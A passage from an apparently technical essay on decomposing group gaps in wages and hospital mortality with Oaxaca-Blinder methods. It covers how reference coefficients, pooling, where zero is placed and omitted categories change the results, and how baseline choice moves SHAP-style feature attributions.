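gap = b*·(X_m − X_w) + [men's average wage − (a* + b*·X_m)] + [(a* + b*·X_w) − women's average wage]

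The first square bracket is the amount by which men earn more than they would under the reference rule, and the second is the amount by which women earn less. Their sum is the unexplained part. The intercept a* cancels out of this sum, so it affects only how the unexplained part divides between an advantage for men and a disadvantage for women.

Economists have mostly considered rules that combine the two existing ones. The table shows the proposals for the company above, where x is years of experience.

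| Reference | Assumed pay rule | Explained | Men's advantage | Women's disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's coefficients | 10 + 2x | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Women's coefficients | 12 + x | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Midpoint | 11 + 1.5x | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Weighted by group size (three quarters men) | 10.5 + 1.75x | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Pooled regression (half men) | 6 + 2.25x | 9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each row reflects a different assumption about how people would be paid without discrimination. If employers underpay women and pay men the fair-market wage, the men's coefficients are the right reference, and ending discrimination would raise women's pay. If employers overpay men and pay women the fair-market wage, the women's coefficients are right, and men's pay would fall. Reimers proposed the midpoint in 1983, which makes sense if employers overvalue one group and undervalue the other to a similar extent. In 1988 Cotton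 weighted the coefficients by group size, which puts the fair pay rule closer to the larger group's current one and gives the midpoint when the groups are the same size.

The pooled regression fits one line to all workers without recording their sex. Neumark argued for it in 1988 using a model in which employers may dislike hiring women, favor men, or both, and Oaxaca and Ransom developed it further in 1994. Of the baselines in the table, only this one leaves the company's average pay unchanged. With equal numbers of men and women, the average is $24, and under the pooled rule men's pay falls by $1.50 and women's rises by the same amount. The midpoint would lower the average to $23.

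None of these rules is a forecast. Oaxaca offers such combinations as a simple approximation to wages right after discrimination suddenly ended, before employers and workers had time to adjust. Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo (2010), in *Decomposition Methods in Economics*, recall the economist H. Gregg Lewis's argument that abolishing unions would probably change non-union workers' wages too, so today's non-union wages do not show what everyone would earn without unions. Similarly, the men's current pay rule may not show how a labor market without discrimination would pay women.

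Researchers have tried to use evidence to choose between the references. *A test of the measures of non-discriminatory wages* (1992) compared them using estimates of how wage discrimination affects employment. Measures that reflected the numbers of majority and minority workers appeared to do better than the coefficients of a single group. This result favors the last two rows of the table over the first two, but it is only as reliable as the estimated employment effects.

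### The trouble with pooling

The pooled slope of 2.25 is odd, because nobody at the company earns $2.25 for a year of experience. To see where it comes from, suppose the company employs as many men as women and the variance of experience within each group is 4. A regression slope is the covariance of experience and wages divided by the variance of experience. Within the groups, the covariance is 4 × 2 = 8 for men and 4 × 1 = 4 for women, or 6 on average. Men also average 2 years more experience than the company as a whole and earn $6 more, while women are below both averages by the same amounts. These differences add 2 × 6 = 12 to the covariance and 2 × 2 = 4 to the variance. The slope is therefore (6 + 12) / (4 + 4) = 2.25.

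Most of the covariance therefore comes from the gap that we wanted to explain. The regression cannot tell that a worker is a man, but it can tell that he has a lot of experience, and it credits his experience with some of the pay he gets for being a man. Jann shows this for a simpler case in which both groups earn the same amount per year of experience and discrimination affects only the intercept. The pooled slope is then

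true slope + (men's extra pay) × Cov(experience, being a man) / Var(experience)

Suppose all workers earn $1.50 per year of experience and men get $6 on top. Experience explains $6 of the $12 gap whether we use men's coefficients, women's coefficients or the midpoint, so there is no index number problem. The covariance of experience with being a man is 1 and the variance of experience is 8, so the pooled slope is 1.5 + 6 × 1/8 = 2.25. With that slope, experience explains $9 of the gap, including half of the men's extra $6. Jann describes the difference between men and women in this case as "explained by sex". Elder, Goddeeris and Haider (2010), in *Unexplained gaps and Oaxaca-Blinder decompositions*, also show that pooling systematically overstates the contribution of observable characteristics.

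The results can be absurd when a characteristic has no effect on pay. Suppose men are 13 centimeters taller than women on average, with a standard deviation of 7 centimeters in each group, and height makes no difference to pay within either group. If the groups are equally large and height is the only characteristic in the pooled regression, height explains 46% of the pay gap, only because it helps to predict who is a man.

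Neumark's defenders can reply that the pooled regression was only a shortcut for a more sensible rule. In Neumark's model, the fair wage for each type of work is the average of men's and women's wages in it, weighted by their shares of the workers. Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Decomposing Inequalities using Machine Learning and Overcoming Common Support Issues*, use machine learning to extend this rule to many characteristics. They estimate the probability that a worker with given characteristics is a man, and use it to weight the pay of men and women with those characteristics. The result is the average wage of all workers who share those characteristics.

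Below 4.8 years of experience, the pooled line, 6 + 2.25x, gives a lower wage than either men or women at the company earn now, which is strange for a world without discrimination. The extended rule avoids this because a weighted average of the two groups' pay can never fall below both. But it still explains a large part of the gap. If experience is normally distributed in each group, it explains about 9.3 of the gap of 12, slightly more than the pooled line does. This is because most workers with a lot of experience are men, so the reference wage for those workers is close to what men earn, while most workers with little experience are women, so theirs is close to what women earn.

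Flachaire and Picard acknowledge that their decomposition is particularly sensitive to irrelevant characteristics. If an analyst adds enough characteristics that predict sex, almost every profile will contain only men or only women. The reference wage for each profile then equals the current wage, and the unexplained part shrinks toward zero no matter how unequal pay is.

Flachaire and Picard accept this because the older references have a problem. Valuing men's characteristics by the women's rule requires women with similar characteristics, and there may be none. Flachaire and Picard cite Strittmatter and Wunsch, who found in data on 1.7 million Swiss employees that 55% of women in the private sector had no comparable men on the ten characteristics that mattered most for men's wages. An analyst can extend the regression line to cases without data, or drop the workers who have no counterpart.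 Flachaire and Picard point out that dropping these workers amounts to assuming that they face no discrimination. Their own rule makes the same assumption more gradually, since a profile with no women gets the men's current wage as its reference.

### Adding an indicator for the group

Jann's remedy keeps the pooled regression but adds an indicator variable that is 1 for men and 0 for women. The indicator absorbs the difference between the groups, so only variation within the groups determines the slope for experience. At the company, the slope becomes 6/4 = 1.5. Experience then explains 6 of the gap, and the indicator's coefficient is the other 6. In the height example, the indicator would reduce height's contribution to zero. Elder and colleagues recommend the indicator's coefficient as a single measure of the unexplained gap, and Fortin and colleagues also prefer this version to pooling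 without an indicator.

*Decomposition Methods in the Social Sciences* (Giesecke and Jann, 2024) teaches these methods with German data that show the same pattern. The data cover 5,462 people aged 25 to 55 in 2015, and the average log wages of men and women differ by 0.205. Education and experience explain 44% of the gap with men's coefficients, 36% with women's and 40% with the midpoint. The pooled regression explains 46%, again more than either group's own coefficients, and adding the group indicator lowers this to 40%. The difference between the men's and women's results is within sampling error, but the extra amount that pooling explains follows from the method.

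One weakness of the version with an indicator is that its slope is an average of the two groups' slopes, weighted by the number of workers in each group and how widely their experience varies. With the same pay rules and average experience, if the variance of men's experience were 12 instead of 4, the slope would be 1.75 and would explain 7 instead of 6. It is hard to see why the spread of men's experience should affect what a fair employer would pay for a year of experience.

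The other weakness is that the regression gives each group its own intercept and does not determine which would apply without discrimination. The lines are 15 + 1.5x for men and 9 + 1.5x for women. If the fair intercept is 15, the company underpays women by 6, and if it is 9, the company overpays men by 6. Any intercept from 9 to 15 gives the same explained and unexplained parts. Giesecke and Jann agree that dividing the unexplained part into an advantage and a disadvantage makes no sense in this version.

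*Average Gaps and Oaxaca–Blinder Decompositions* (Słoczyński, 2020) helps explain what each reference measures. At the company, a man with x years of experience earns 10 + 2x and a woman with the same experience earns 12 + x, so he earns x − 2 more. Because this gap grows with experience, a single figure for it has to be an average over some population, and the choice of reference coefficients determines which one. Using men's coefficients averages the gap over the women, who have 6 years of experience on average, and gives 4, while using women's coefficients averages it over the men, who have 10 years on average, and gives 8. The population we average over thus plays a similar role to the reference distribution for an attribution.

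This view makes some of the compromises look less natural. Suppose three quarters of the workers are men. The gap averaged over everyone at the company is then 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7. Cotton's weights leave only 5 unexplained, because they put more weight on the men's coefficients when there are more men, and this gives more weight to the women's gap of 4. Getting the average over everyone requires reversing the weights, which Słoczyński's own version of the decomposition in effect does.

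The coefficient of the group indicator has the same peculiarity. If experience varies equally within both groups and only 10% of the workers are women, the coefficient is 4.4, close to the average loss for women. If 90% are women, it is 7.6, close to the average gain for men. Two companies could have the same pay rules and the same averages for each sex but report very different unexplained gaps because one employs a larger share of women. For studies of black and white Americans, Słoczyński concludes that the usual regression estimate is close to the average loss for black people in most datasets, but not in those where black people are the majority.

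### Averaging over the two orders

The index number problem comes from the order of switching, so the Shapley value, which averages over the possible orders, may look like a solution. Either the pay rule or the workers' characteristics can switch first. Experience contributes 4 when it switches first and 8 when it switches last, for an average of 6. The same is true of the pay rule.

For any pair of regression lines, the average contribution of experience is

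½·b_w·(X_m − X_w) + ½·b_m·(X_m − X_w) = ½·(b_m + b_w)·(X_m − X_w)

This is the explained part with the midpoint as the reference. The Shapley value therefore gives the same split that Reimers proposed in 1983 and that Kitagawa proposed for death rates in 1955. Koh (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups*, proves the result for any number of characteristics and notes that it agrees with a general framework for decompositions that Shorrocks published in 2013.

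Koh's method also works when the two groups' pay rules are nonlinear models, such as neural networks. It needs only four averages, which are each group's predicted outcome under its own model and under the other group's model. At the company, these are 30, 18, 22 and 22. The explained part of the gap is the average of the two possible contributions of the characteristics, and the rest is attributed to the switch in models.

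Dividing the explained part among individual characteristics is harder. If education switches before experience, the calculation needs artificial workers with men's education and women's experience, and the data do not determine which man's education goes with which woman's experience. Filling in absent features in an attribution poses a similar problem. Koh pairs men with women so that their standardized characteristics differ as little as possible on average, which avoids many unlikely combinations. The pairing affects how much credit each characteristic gets only if the average of the two models contains interactions between characteristics. It never affects the overall split between the explained and unexplained parts, because Koh switches all the characteristics together, either before or after the model. If the model could switch after only some of the characteristics, the unexplained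 part would also involve artificial workers.

Giesecke and Jann point out that the midpoint is the only proposed reference that treats coefficients and characteristics alike. It values the difference in characteristics at the average of the two groups' coefficients, and the difference in coefficients at the average of their characteristics. Swapping the group labels changes only the sign of the result. An analyst who doesn't know which group's pay is closer to fair might reasonably want this symmetry.

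Someone who thinks that employers pay men the market wage and underpay women has a reason to reject the midpoint. On that view the explained part is 8, and averaging it with 4 mixes a right answer with a wrong one. The uniqueness theorem for Shapley values doesn't answer this objection, because its symmetry condition concerns how to share credit between the two switches, not what employers would pay without discrimination. The midpoint is also a choice of reference coefficients, and it corresponds to a world in which everyone's pay follows a rule halfway between the two existing ones.

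### Where zero lies

Many researchers also want to know which characteristics the unexplained part comes from. For example, women might earn less because employers reward their experience less, or because they get less whatever their experience. The formula seems to separate these two effects. With men's coefficients as the reference, the unexplained 4 is the sum of (2 − 1) × 6 = +6 for the return to experience and 10 − 12 = −2 for the intercept. Women's lower returns to experience appear to more than account for the unexplained gap, while the intercept appears to favor women.

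If we count experience from year 6 instead, a worker with six years has a value of 0 and one with ten years has a value of 4. Nobody's pay changes, but the men's rule becomes 22 + 2x and the women's becomes 18 + x. Women average 0 on the new scale, so the return to experience contributes (2 − 1) × 0 = 0. The intercept contributes 22 − 18 = +4. The unexplained part is still 4, but all of it now appears to come from the intercept.

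Both versions describe the same two lines. The intercepts compare a man and a woman at the point we call zero. That point is a new hire on the first scale, where women earn $2 more, and a worker with six years of experience on the second, where men earn $4 more. Jann gives the general rule that adding a constant to a characteristic moves that constant, multiplied by the difference in slopes, from the intercept to the returns. The explained part does not change, because the constant cancels when we subtract one group's average from the other's.

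Jann concludes that dividing the unexplained part in this way is meaningful only for characteristics with a natural zero. Experience has one, but a test score may not. Even a natural zero can be far from any real case. In the German data, everyone has between 7 and 18 years of education, but an intercept at zero years describes people with none. With education measured from zero, Giesecke and Jann attribute 0.052 of the unexplained gap in log wages to returns to education. With education measured from its average, that contribution is 0.0005, and the difference moves to the intercept.

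Categories have no zero, so to include a worker's highest degree in a regression, an analyst has to leave out one category and measure the others against it. Oaxaca and Ransom showed in 1999 how much can depend on this choice, and Oaxaca's notes include an example with American college and university professors. The pay gap between men and women was 26.6 log points, or hundredths of a log unit, of which 9 were unexplained. When the omitted category was professors with no advanced degree, differences in the returns to degrees contributed −19.3 points and the intercept +21.9, which suggests that women get much better returns to their degrees than men. When it was professors with a Ph.D., the contributions were −1.1 and +3.7, which suggests that there is hardly any difference in returns.

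In American data, Fortin and colleagues found that the contribution of industry pay differences to the unexplained gap in log wages changed sign with the choice of omitted category. The contribution was a statistically significant −0.092 when the omitted category was construction, transport and similar industries, and +0.014 when it was education, health and public administration. F. L. Jones had noticed the problem in 1983 and called the detailed split of the unexplained part "arbitrary and uninterpretable" in most applications.

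In 2005 Yun proposed a fix that gives the same answer whichever category is omitted. It requires each group's coefficients for the categories to add up to zero, so they measure deviations from the average category. The result is the same as running the decomposition once with each category omitted and averaging the answers.

Suppose a company has three job grades, and men earn $1 more than women in the lowest grade, $3 more in the middle grade and $8 more in the top grade. Half the women are in the lowest grade, 30% in the middle and 20% at the top. With men's coefficients as the reference, the unexplained part is 0.5 × $1 + 0.3 × $3 + 0.2 × $8 = $3. The table shows how this $3 divides between the intercept and the job grades.

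| Convention | Intercept | Job grades |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest grade omitted | 1 | 2 |
| Middle grade omitted | 3 | 0 |
| Top grade omitted | 8 | −5 |
| Yun's average | 4 | −1 |
| Average weighted by the size of the grades | 3.2 | −0.2 |

The last row is based on assumed shares of 40%, 40% and 20% of all workers in the lowest, middle and top grades. Yun's method gives the top grade the same weight as the others, although it has half as many workers as each of them. Jann mentions weighting by size as an alternative and concludes that Yun's method is still somewhat arbitrary. Yun acknowledged in 2008 that "some degree of arbitrariness" is unavoidable.

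Fortin and colleagues' stronger objection is that the averages may have no simple meaning. An intercept of 1 is what men gain in the lowest grade, but an intercept of 4 does not describe the gap in any grade. Because each group's coefficients must add up to zero, men also can't have higher returns than women in every grade, however the company pays them, and any general advantage ends up in the intercept. If the weights come from the sample, the results are hard to compare across studies. Omitting a conventional category, such as high-school graduates, at least avoids this problem.

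A researcher can avoid the problem by reporting the gap within each category. The gaps of $1, $3 and $8 are the same whichever grade the researcher omits. Fortin and colleagues also propose multiplying each gap by the share of women in the category. In this example, that assigns 17% of the unexplained gap to the lowest grade, 30% to the middle and 53% to the top. These percentages show where the unexplained gap arises, but they don't separate the effect of grades from the effect of being a woman.

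An all-zeros baseline for a model's inputs depends on a similar convention, because recoding a feature changes which real value counts as zero. The convention causes more trouble for attributions because moving the baseline also changes the total to be divided, while economists' choice of zero affects only how they divide the unexplained part of the gap.

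## How often the reference group changes the answer in real data

Switching the reference coefficients changes the size of the explained part. If it also changes the sign, one analyst will conclude that differences in characteristics widen a gap and another that they narrow it. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues looked for such reversals in real data in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026), and they know of no earlier systematic search.

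### Reversals in hospital data

Quintero and colleagues used records of 3,429 intensive-care patients to compare the shares of men and women who died in the hospital. The measured characteristics were age, type of intensive-care unit, and heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and urine output on admission. To imitate analysts who have data on only some patients, they formed 139 subsets, such as patients of similar age or with a fever. In each subset, they ran the decomposition with each of five kinds of model, once with women as the reference group and once with men. The most complex model was TabPFN, a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) pretrained to make predictions from tables of data.

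The table shows how many subsets had a reversal. Some had one in both parts.

| Model | Either part | Explained part | Unexplained part | Either part, significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 27 | 11 | 17 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 29 | 9 | 21 | 2 |
| Neural network | 62 | 42 | 49 | 17 |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 62 | 33 | 47 | 10 |
| TabPFN | 76 | 33 | 56 | 19 |

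Signs changed in 19% of the subsets with linear regression and in 55% with TabPFN. But only 2 of the 27 linear reversals were significant, even though Quintero and colleagues require just one of the two estimates to differ significantly from zero. In the other 25, neither estimate had a reliable sign. The counts also don't measure how often signs would reverse in published studies, because 100 of the 139 subsets are random samples of the same patients.

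One of the two significant linear reversals comes from 816 patients whose heart rate on admission was above the median but not in the top quarter. The men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than the women's. With women as the reference, differences in characteristics explain +2.1 points of this gap, which is significant at the 1% level. With men as the reference, they explain −0.7 points, which is not significant. A doctor who saw only the first result might investigate why men arrive in worse condition, but would have no reason to after seeing only the second.

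The result reverses mostly because the regression coefficients for age and temperature differ between women and men. The men were 3.9 years older on average. Among women, each year of age raised the predicted risk of death by 0.39 points, so the age difference explains 1.5 points at the women's coefficient. Among men, the coefficient for age was almost exactly zero. The men also had slightly higher temperatures, which explains +0.1 points at the women's coefficient and −0.8 at the men's.

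Age very likely does affect a man's risk in intensive care, so chance probably played a part in this result. The two explained parts differ by 2.8 points, about twice the standard error if we treat them as independent, and Quintero and colleagues chose this subset because it showed a reversal. The explained part was positive for both references with XGBoost (0.4 and 2.9 points), the neural network and TabPFN. The case is therefore weak evidence about men and women in intensive care, but it shows that an analyst who follows standard practice can reach either conclusion from the same patients.

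The problem persists in larger samples. Quintero and colleagues also analyzed 871,849 full-time workers from the Census Bureau's 2016 American Community Survey. Within single industries and states, they compared black and white workers, men and women, and workers born in the United States and abroad. Linear regression produced reversals in 35 of 217 comparisons of log income (11 significant at 5%) and in 60 of 183 comparisons of health insurance coverage (33 significant). LightGBM, another method based on decision trees, produced more reversals than linear regression for insurance (97) but fewer for income (29). More complex models therefore do not always produce more reversals, although they did in the hospital data.

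### What makes a sign change

With only one characteristic, switching the reference group changes the sign of the explained part when that characteristic raises the outcome in one group and lowers it in the other. The unexplained part is the gap between the two groups' regression lines, measured at one group's average or the other's depending on the reference group, so its sign changes when the lines cross between those averages.

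Quintero and colleagues illustrate this with invented data on blood pressure. Group H has an average body mass index of 25, and its average blood pressure at index x is 110.4 + x. Group K has an average index of 27, and its average blood pressure at index x is 100 + 1.4x. The two lines cross at an index of 26. The gap in average blood pressure, H minus K, is −2.4, and its unexplained part is −0.4 with H's coefficients and +0.4 with K's. Sampling error or a badly chosen model can't have caused this change of sign, because the example uses the true lines. Other invented numbers give far larger discrepancies, such as explained parts of 51 and −49 for a gap of 1.

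Quintero and colleagues tested whether reversals require such carefully chosen numbers by calculating what share of all possible coefficients produces one. They rescaled each characteristic so that its average is 0 in one group and 1 in the other, which makes the explained part the sum of the reference group's coefficients. If every coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere between −M and M, each group's sum is positive half the time. Switching the reference group therefore reverses the explained part's sign in half of the possible cases, regardless of M or the number of characteristics. For the unexplained part, the share is a quarter with one characteristic, exceeds 40% with a modest number and approaches a half as the number grows.

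Reversals are less common in real data because the two groups' coefficients are not independent. Most things that raise a man's risk of dying also raise a woman's, which may be why the explained part changed sign in only 11 of the 139 hospital subsets with linear regression. The result of one half shows that reversals are more than a mathematical curiosity, but it does not predict how often they will occur.

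The unexplained part cannot change sign if characteristics also add more to the predicted outcome for the group with the higher intercept, at both groups' averages. This condition held in 182 of the 400 Census comparisons and in none of the hospital subsets. It can fail just because of where the chosen scale puts zero, since that changes the intercepts. Whether the two groups' fitted lines cross between the averages does not depend on the scale.

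### Averaging the two answers or reporting both

The Shapley value would average the two explained parts, which gives +0.7 points in the heart-rate case. Explained parts of 0.6 and 0.8 would give the same average, so a reader who sees only the average cannot tell whether the references agree. Quintero and colleagues therefore reject averaging. They also reject pooled references, because there are many ways to pool two groups and no obvious reason to prefer one. In wage studies, a pooled rule is meant to represent pay without discrimination, but a comparison of two hospitals may have no equivalent.

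They object to the average only when it is reported alone, and they recommend that analysts always report both references. Fitting both regressions is easy, yet they list many published studies that give one reference with no argument for leaving out the other.

Whether both answers matter for a particular decision is a separate question. Quintero and colleagues doubt that the two directions correspond to different policy questions in their hospital example, but the example suggests that they do.

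Suppose the managers of hospital H are considering adopting hospital K's methods. They need to know how H's patients would do under K's treatment, which means applying K's coefficients to them. Managers at K who are considering H's methods would need to apply H's coefficients to K's patients.

Opposite signs need not contradict each other. In the blood pressure example, if the lines reflect the effects of care, group H's average would be 0.4 units lower under K's rule, and group K's would be 0.4 units lower under H's, so each group would do better under the other's care. Reporting only one of the two numbers, or their average of zero, would hide this.

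A specific question about pay can also determine which reference to use. Słoczyński considers it reasonable to ask what black workers would earn under the pay rule for white workers, which requires the white workers' coefficients. An analyst with a specific decision to make can report the result from the matching reference as the main one and the result from the other as a check. It is best to choose the main reference before calculating the results because, as Quintero and colleagues acknowledge, a researcher could otherwise pick whichever reference gives the preferred answer.

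### Wage gaps under several references

A conclusion can change even when the sign stays the same. Fortin and colleagues used an American survey from 2000 to decompose the pay gap between 2,655 men and 2,654 women aged 35 to 43. The men's and women's average log wages differed by 0.233.

| Reference | Explained | Unexplained | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's coefficients | 0.197 | 0.036 | 15% |
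| Women's coefficients | 0.136 | 0.097 | 42% |
| Weighted average of the two | 0.167 | 0.066 | 28% |
| Pooled regression with a group indicator | 0.142 | 0.092 | 39% |

When men's coefficients are the reference, the unexplained part is not significantly different from zero at the 5% level, so an analyst could report that measured characteristics account for the gap. The unexplained part is clearly significant with each of the other references.

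Most of the difference between the first two rows comes from part-time work. On average, the women had spent 13.5% of their working lives in part-time jobs and the men 4.9%. Part-time work was associated with a much larger reduction in wages among men than among women, so the difference in time spent part-time explains 0.064 of the gap at the men's coefficient and 0.017 at the women's. Few men work part-time for long, and those who do may be unusual in other ways that lower their pay, so the men's coefficient may be a poor guide to what women would earn.

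In other data, the choice of reference hardly matters. Flachaire and Picard studied 29,217 American workers in 2012, among whom the gap between men's and women's log wages was 0.261. Linear regression left 0.288 unexplained with women's coefficients as the reference and 0.271 with men's, and machine learning gave almost the same figures. The unexplained part is larger than the gap because the women's measured characteristics predict slightly higher pay than the men's. Those characteristics included education, marital status, region and a measure of experience, but not part-time work.

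Many researchers skip the decomposition and report the coefficient of a group indicator from a single regression. Słoczyński points out that this coefficient leans toward the gap for the smaller group. The effect is large in data from a 1970s work program, where 79% of the 308 participants in the sample were black. The regression estimate of the gap in log wages between black and white participants is 0.28. This is close to the average gain for white participants, 0.30, but the average loss for black participants is only 0.07. The estimated loss has a standard error of 0.17 and rises to 0.21 with a simpler set of control variables, so its true size can't be determined from this sample. The regression estimate is 0.28 with either set.

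The coefficient can mislead in the other direction when the disadvantaged group is small. About 14% of the children in a kindergarten study were black. The regression gives a gap of 0.07 standard deviations in the children's first mathematics test. This is close to the average loss of 0.05 for black children, but below the gap of 0.11 averaged over all the children.

### Whether flexible models help

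A linear model may fit pay or mortality badly, and a more flexible model could in principle reduce the disagreement between references. Flachaire and Picard's second dataset, which covers 712 Hispanic workers in Chicago, gives slight support for this. Log wages were 0.143 higher for workers born in the United States than for those born abroad. Linear regression leaves 0.066 unexplained with foreign-born workers as the reference and 0.122 with native-born workers. A machine-learning method that combines a model of wages with a model of group membership gives 0.116 and 0.118. But the standard errors are about 0.08, so the close agreement may be due to chance.

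Flexible models do not solve the problem of workers who have no counterpart in the other group, because their predictions for these workers can be arbitrary, while a straight line at least continues predictably beyond the data. Analysts can instead give more weight to members of the reference group who resemble the other group. This method divides by the probability that a person with given characteristics belongs to the reference group, so when that probability is close to zero, a few people get enormous weights. In the Chicago data, the simplest machine-learning version of this method gives an unexplained part of −0.08 with one reference group and 0.45 with the other.

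Flachaire and Picard's own reference, the average pay of all workers with the same characteristics, avoids this division. It gives 0.109 with a standard error of 0.046, which is more precise than the result from either group's reference. But it is sensitive to irrelevant variables that help predict group membership. Machine learning will not reliably drop these variables, because the method needs good predictions of group membership. Adding a group indicator to the regression removes their effect, but Flachaire and Picard argue that this changes the reference rather than correcting an error. The new reference weights the two groups' pay in the same proportions for every worker, whatever the mix of men and women with that worker's characteristics.

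Flexible models cause another difficulty when analysts want to know which characteristics are treated differently between groups. In *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025) proved that functional ANOVA can show a difference in treatment where none exists. Functional ANOVA splits a model's output into an overall average, a term for each feature and terms for combinations of features.

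Suppose a company pays everyone $2 for each year of experience, and men average 10 years and women 6. Functional ANOVA expresses men's pay as $20 plus $2 for each year above 10, and women's as $12 plus $2 for each year above 6. Both formulas describe the same pay rule, but for a woman with 6 years of experience, the experience term is −$8 in the men's formula and zero in the women's. An analyst who compares these terms would conclude that the company rewards men's experience less. The men's constant is $8 higher, which offsets the −$8, so the total unexplained part is correctly zero.

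This is another case of the problem of where zero lies, because each version measures experience from its own group's average. Accumulated Local Effects, a method that adds up a model's slopes along each feature, can produce similar errors when features interact. Quintero and colleagues proved that, for features with discrete values and under some smoothness conditions, a method is safe for every pair of populations only if its terms do not depend on the population. A uniform distribution over all possible inputs meets this requirement, but it may include inputs that never occur. For any one pair of groups, using the same reference distribution for both is enough, because identical models then have identical terms.

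### Unmeasured characteristics and causes

Whichever reference and model an analyst uses, the unexplained part can include the effects of characteristics missing from the data. Hospital records, for example, only include results for tests that doctors ordered. If men arrive with more chronic illness and nobody records it, the extra deaths it causes can look like the result of worse treatment.

The choice of which characteristics to control for can matter more than the choice of reference group. Słoczyński reanalyzed the wages of 3,841 American men. With controls only for age and Hispanic origin, the average loss for black men was 0.36 in log wages. Adding scores from a military aptitude test reduced it to 0.10, and then adding education raised it to 0.15. Education belongs in the comparison, according to an earlier study of these data, because black men tend to get more of it than white men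 with the same scores. Replacing the average loss for black men with the average gain for white men changed none of the three estimates by more than 0.05.

A pay gap can sometimes be divided validly into explained and unexplained parts even when a relevant characteristic is missing from the data. Suppose ability raises both education and pay but is not measured. The coefficient for education will then be too high because it includes some of the effect of ability. Fortin and colleagues show that the division can still be valid if people with the same measured characteristics have the same distribution of ability in both groups. This assumption cannot be confirmed from the data. It would fail, for instance, if black and white workers with equal years of schooling had attended schools of different quality.

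Even if a decomposition included every relevant characteristic, the unexplained part would not measure the effect of being a woman or being black. Flachaire and Picard point out that no experiment could assign people to these groups at random. Characteristics such as education and occupation also come after group membership and may result from discrimination. If employers keep women out of well-paid occupations, a decomposition that includes occupation will count the resulting loss as explained. The decomposition also leaves out people without jobs, and the reasons for not working may differ between men and women.

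Fortin and colleagues describe decompositions as a form of accounting, which can show where a gap is large but not what produces it. They suggest studying how men and women choose their fields of study and occupations if differences in occupation account for much of a pay gap.

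## Experiments that change the baseline for a model's inputs

A researcher can change the baseline while keeping the trained model and the input the same, so any change in the attributions comes from the baseline, apart from sampling error. The experiment is less clean when economists switch the reference group, because they also switch to a different fitted model, and chance differences between the two models can affect the result.

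### A loan, an income and a bicycle rental

Merrick and Taly ran three early experiments of this kind. In one, the rejected Lending Club borrower's debt-to-income ratio had an attribution of zero when the baseline was all applications, but 0.03 when it was only accepted ones. The first attribution was zero because larger effects cancelled out. The ratio raised the borrower's score by 0.04 compared with one group that made up 24% of applications, and lowered it by 0.06 compared with another that made up 14%.

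Recently opened accounts were the largest factor with both of those baselines, but not when Merrick and Taly used a uniform reference distribution. Address then had an attribution of 0.07, credit score 0.05 and recently opened accounts 0.03.

The uniform distribution gave an odder result for a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. Merrick and Taly picked a person who was highly educated but received a score of only about 0.06 from the model. The table shows how the attributions depend on the comparison. The last five rows are groups of real people, which Merrick and Taly formed by clustering the references by the attributions they produced.

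| Baseline | Average score | Marital status | Relationship | Capital gains | Education | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the data | 0.24 | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Uniform | 0.82 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.79 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Group with 55% of people | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Group with 28% | 0.31 | −0.21 | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| Group with 10% | 0.67 | −0.28 | −0.15 | −0.01 | −0.15 | −0.02 |
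| Group with 4% | 0.99 | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.70 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Group with 2% | 0.67 | −0.14 | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.47 | 0.03 |

With the uniform baseline, nearly all of the attribution goes to capital gain, although this person had none. Over 90% of people in the data have a capital gain of exactly zero, but a number drawn at random from the feature's whole range is almost never zero. This person is therefore being compared with imaginary people who nearly all have capital gains, and whose average score from the model is 0.82. Few people would want to make this comparison, although the attribution is correct for it.

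Education's average attribution is close to zero when the baseline is everyone in the data. But education lowers the score by 0.47 compared with one small group and raises it by 0.08 compared with a larger one. Over half of the references have scores close to the person's own, so they produce almost no attributions and pull every average toward zero.

In the bicycle-rental model, changing the baseline population hardly affected the attribution to the hour of the day. The attribution was 3 rentals when the baseline was the real data, 3 when it was a uniform distribution, and 6 when Merrick and Taly drew each feature separately. An analyst who tried all three might conclude that the hour doesn't matter much, even though large effects with opposite signs cancel out in the average over the real data.

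Each experiment covers one prediction by a model with five features. Merrick and Taly chose the loan and income cases because the predictions were surprising. The results show how far attributions can move when the baseline changes, but not how often they move that far.

### Drawing the reference set again

To save computing time, analysts usually compare a case with only a sample of the chosen population. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much the particular sample matters. They computed attributions for the same model and inputs using five separate draws of 100 reference cases from the training data, a sample size common in SHAP's official tutorials. The table shows how often the most important feature differed between draws when the model was a transformer for tabular data.

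| Dataset | Cases explained | Pairs of draws with different top features | Cases where the five draws did not all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

In Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting serious late payment, drawing a second set of reference cases changed the top feature more than 40% of the time, although the attributions moved only slightly. Hwang and colleagues suggest that several features had attributions of similar size, so small changes could reorder them. This dataset has ten features, and the software could evaluate all 1,024 combinations of present and absent features, so the choice of reference cases probably accounts for nearly all of the disagreement. German Credit has 16 features, so the software also had to sample the combinations, which adds more randomness.

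A model's confidence in a prediction doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. One German Credit applicant had a predicted 94% probability of being a bad risk. In one run, the top three features were the amount of credit, existing credits and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the checking account and credit history. This applicant was unusual, because for the median applicant three features stayed among the top three in at least four of the five runs.

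Larger reference samples make the top features more consistent. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the set of top three features differed in 49% of pairs with 100 reference cases and in 19% with 1,600. Larger samples also take longer to run, and explaining the 9,000 test cases with 100 references already took about a day on one graphics processor.

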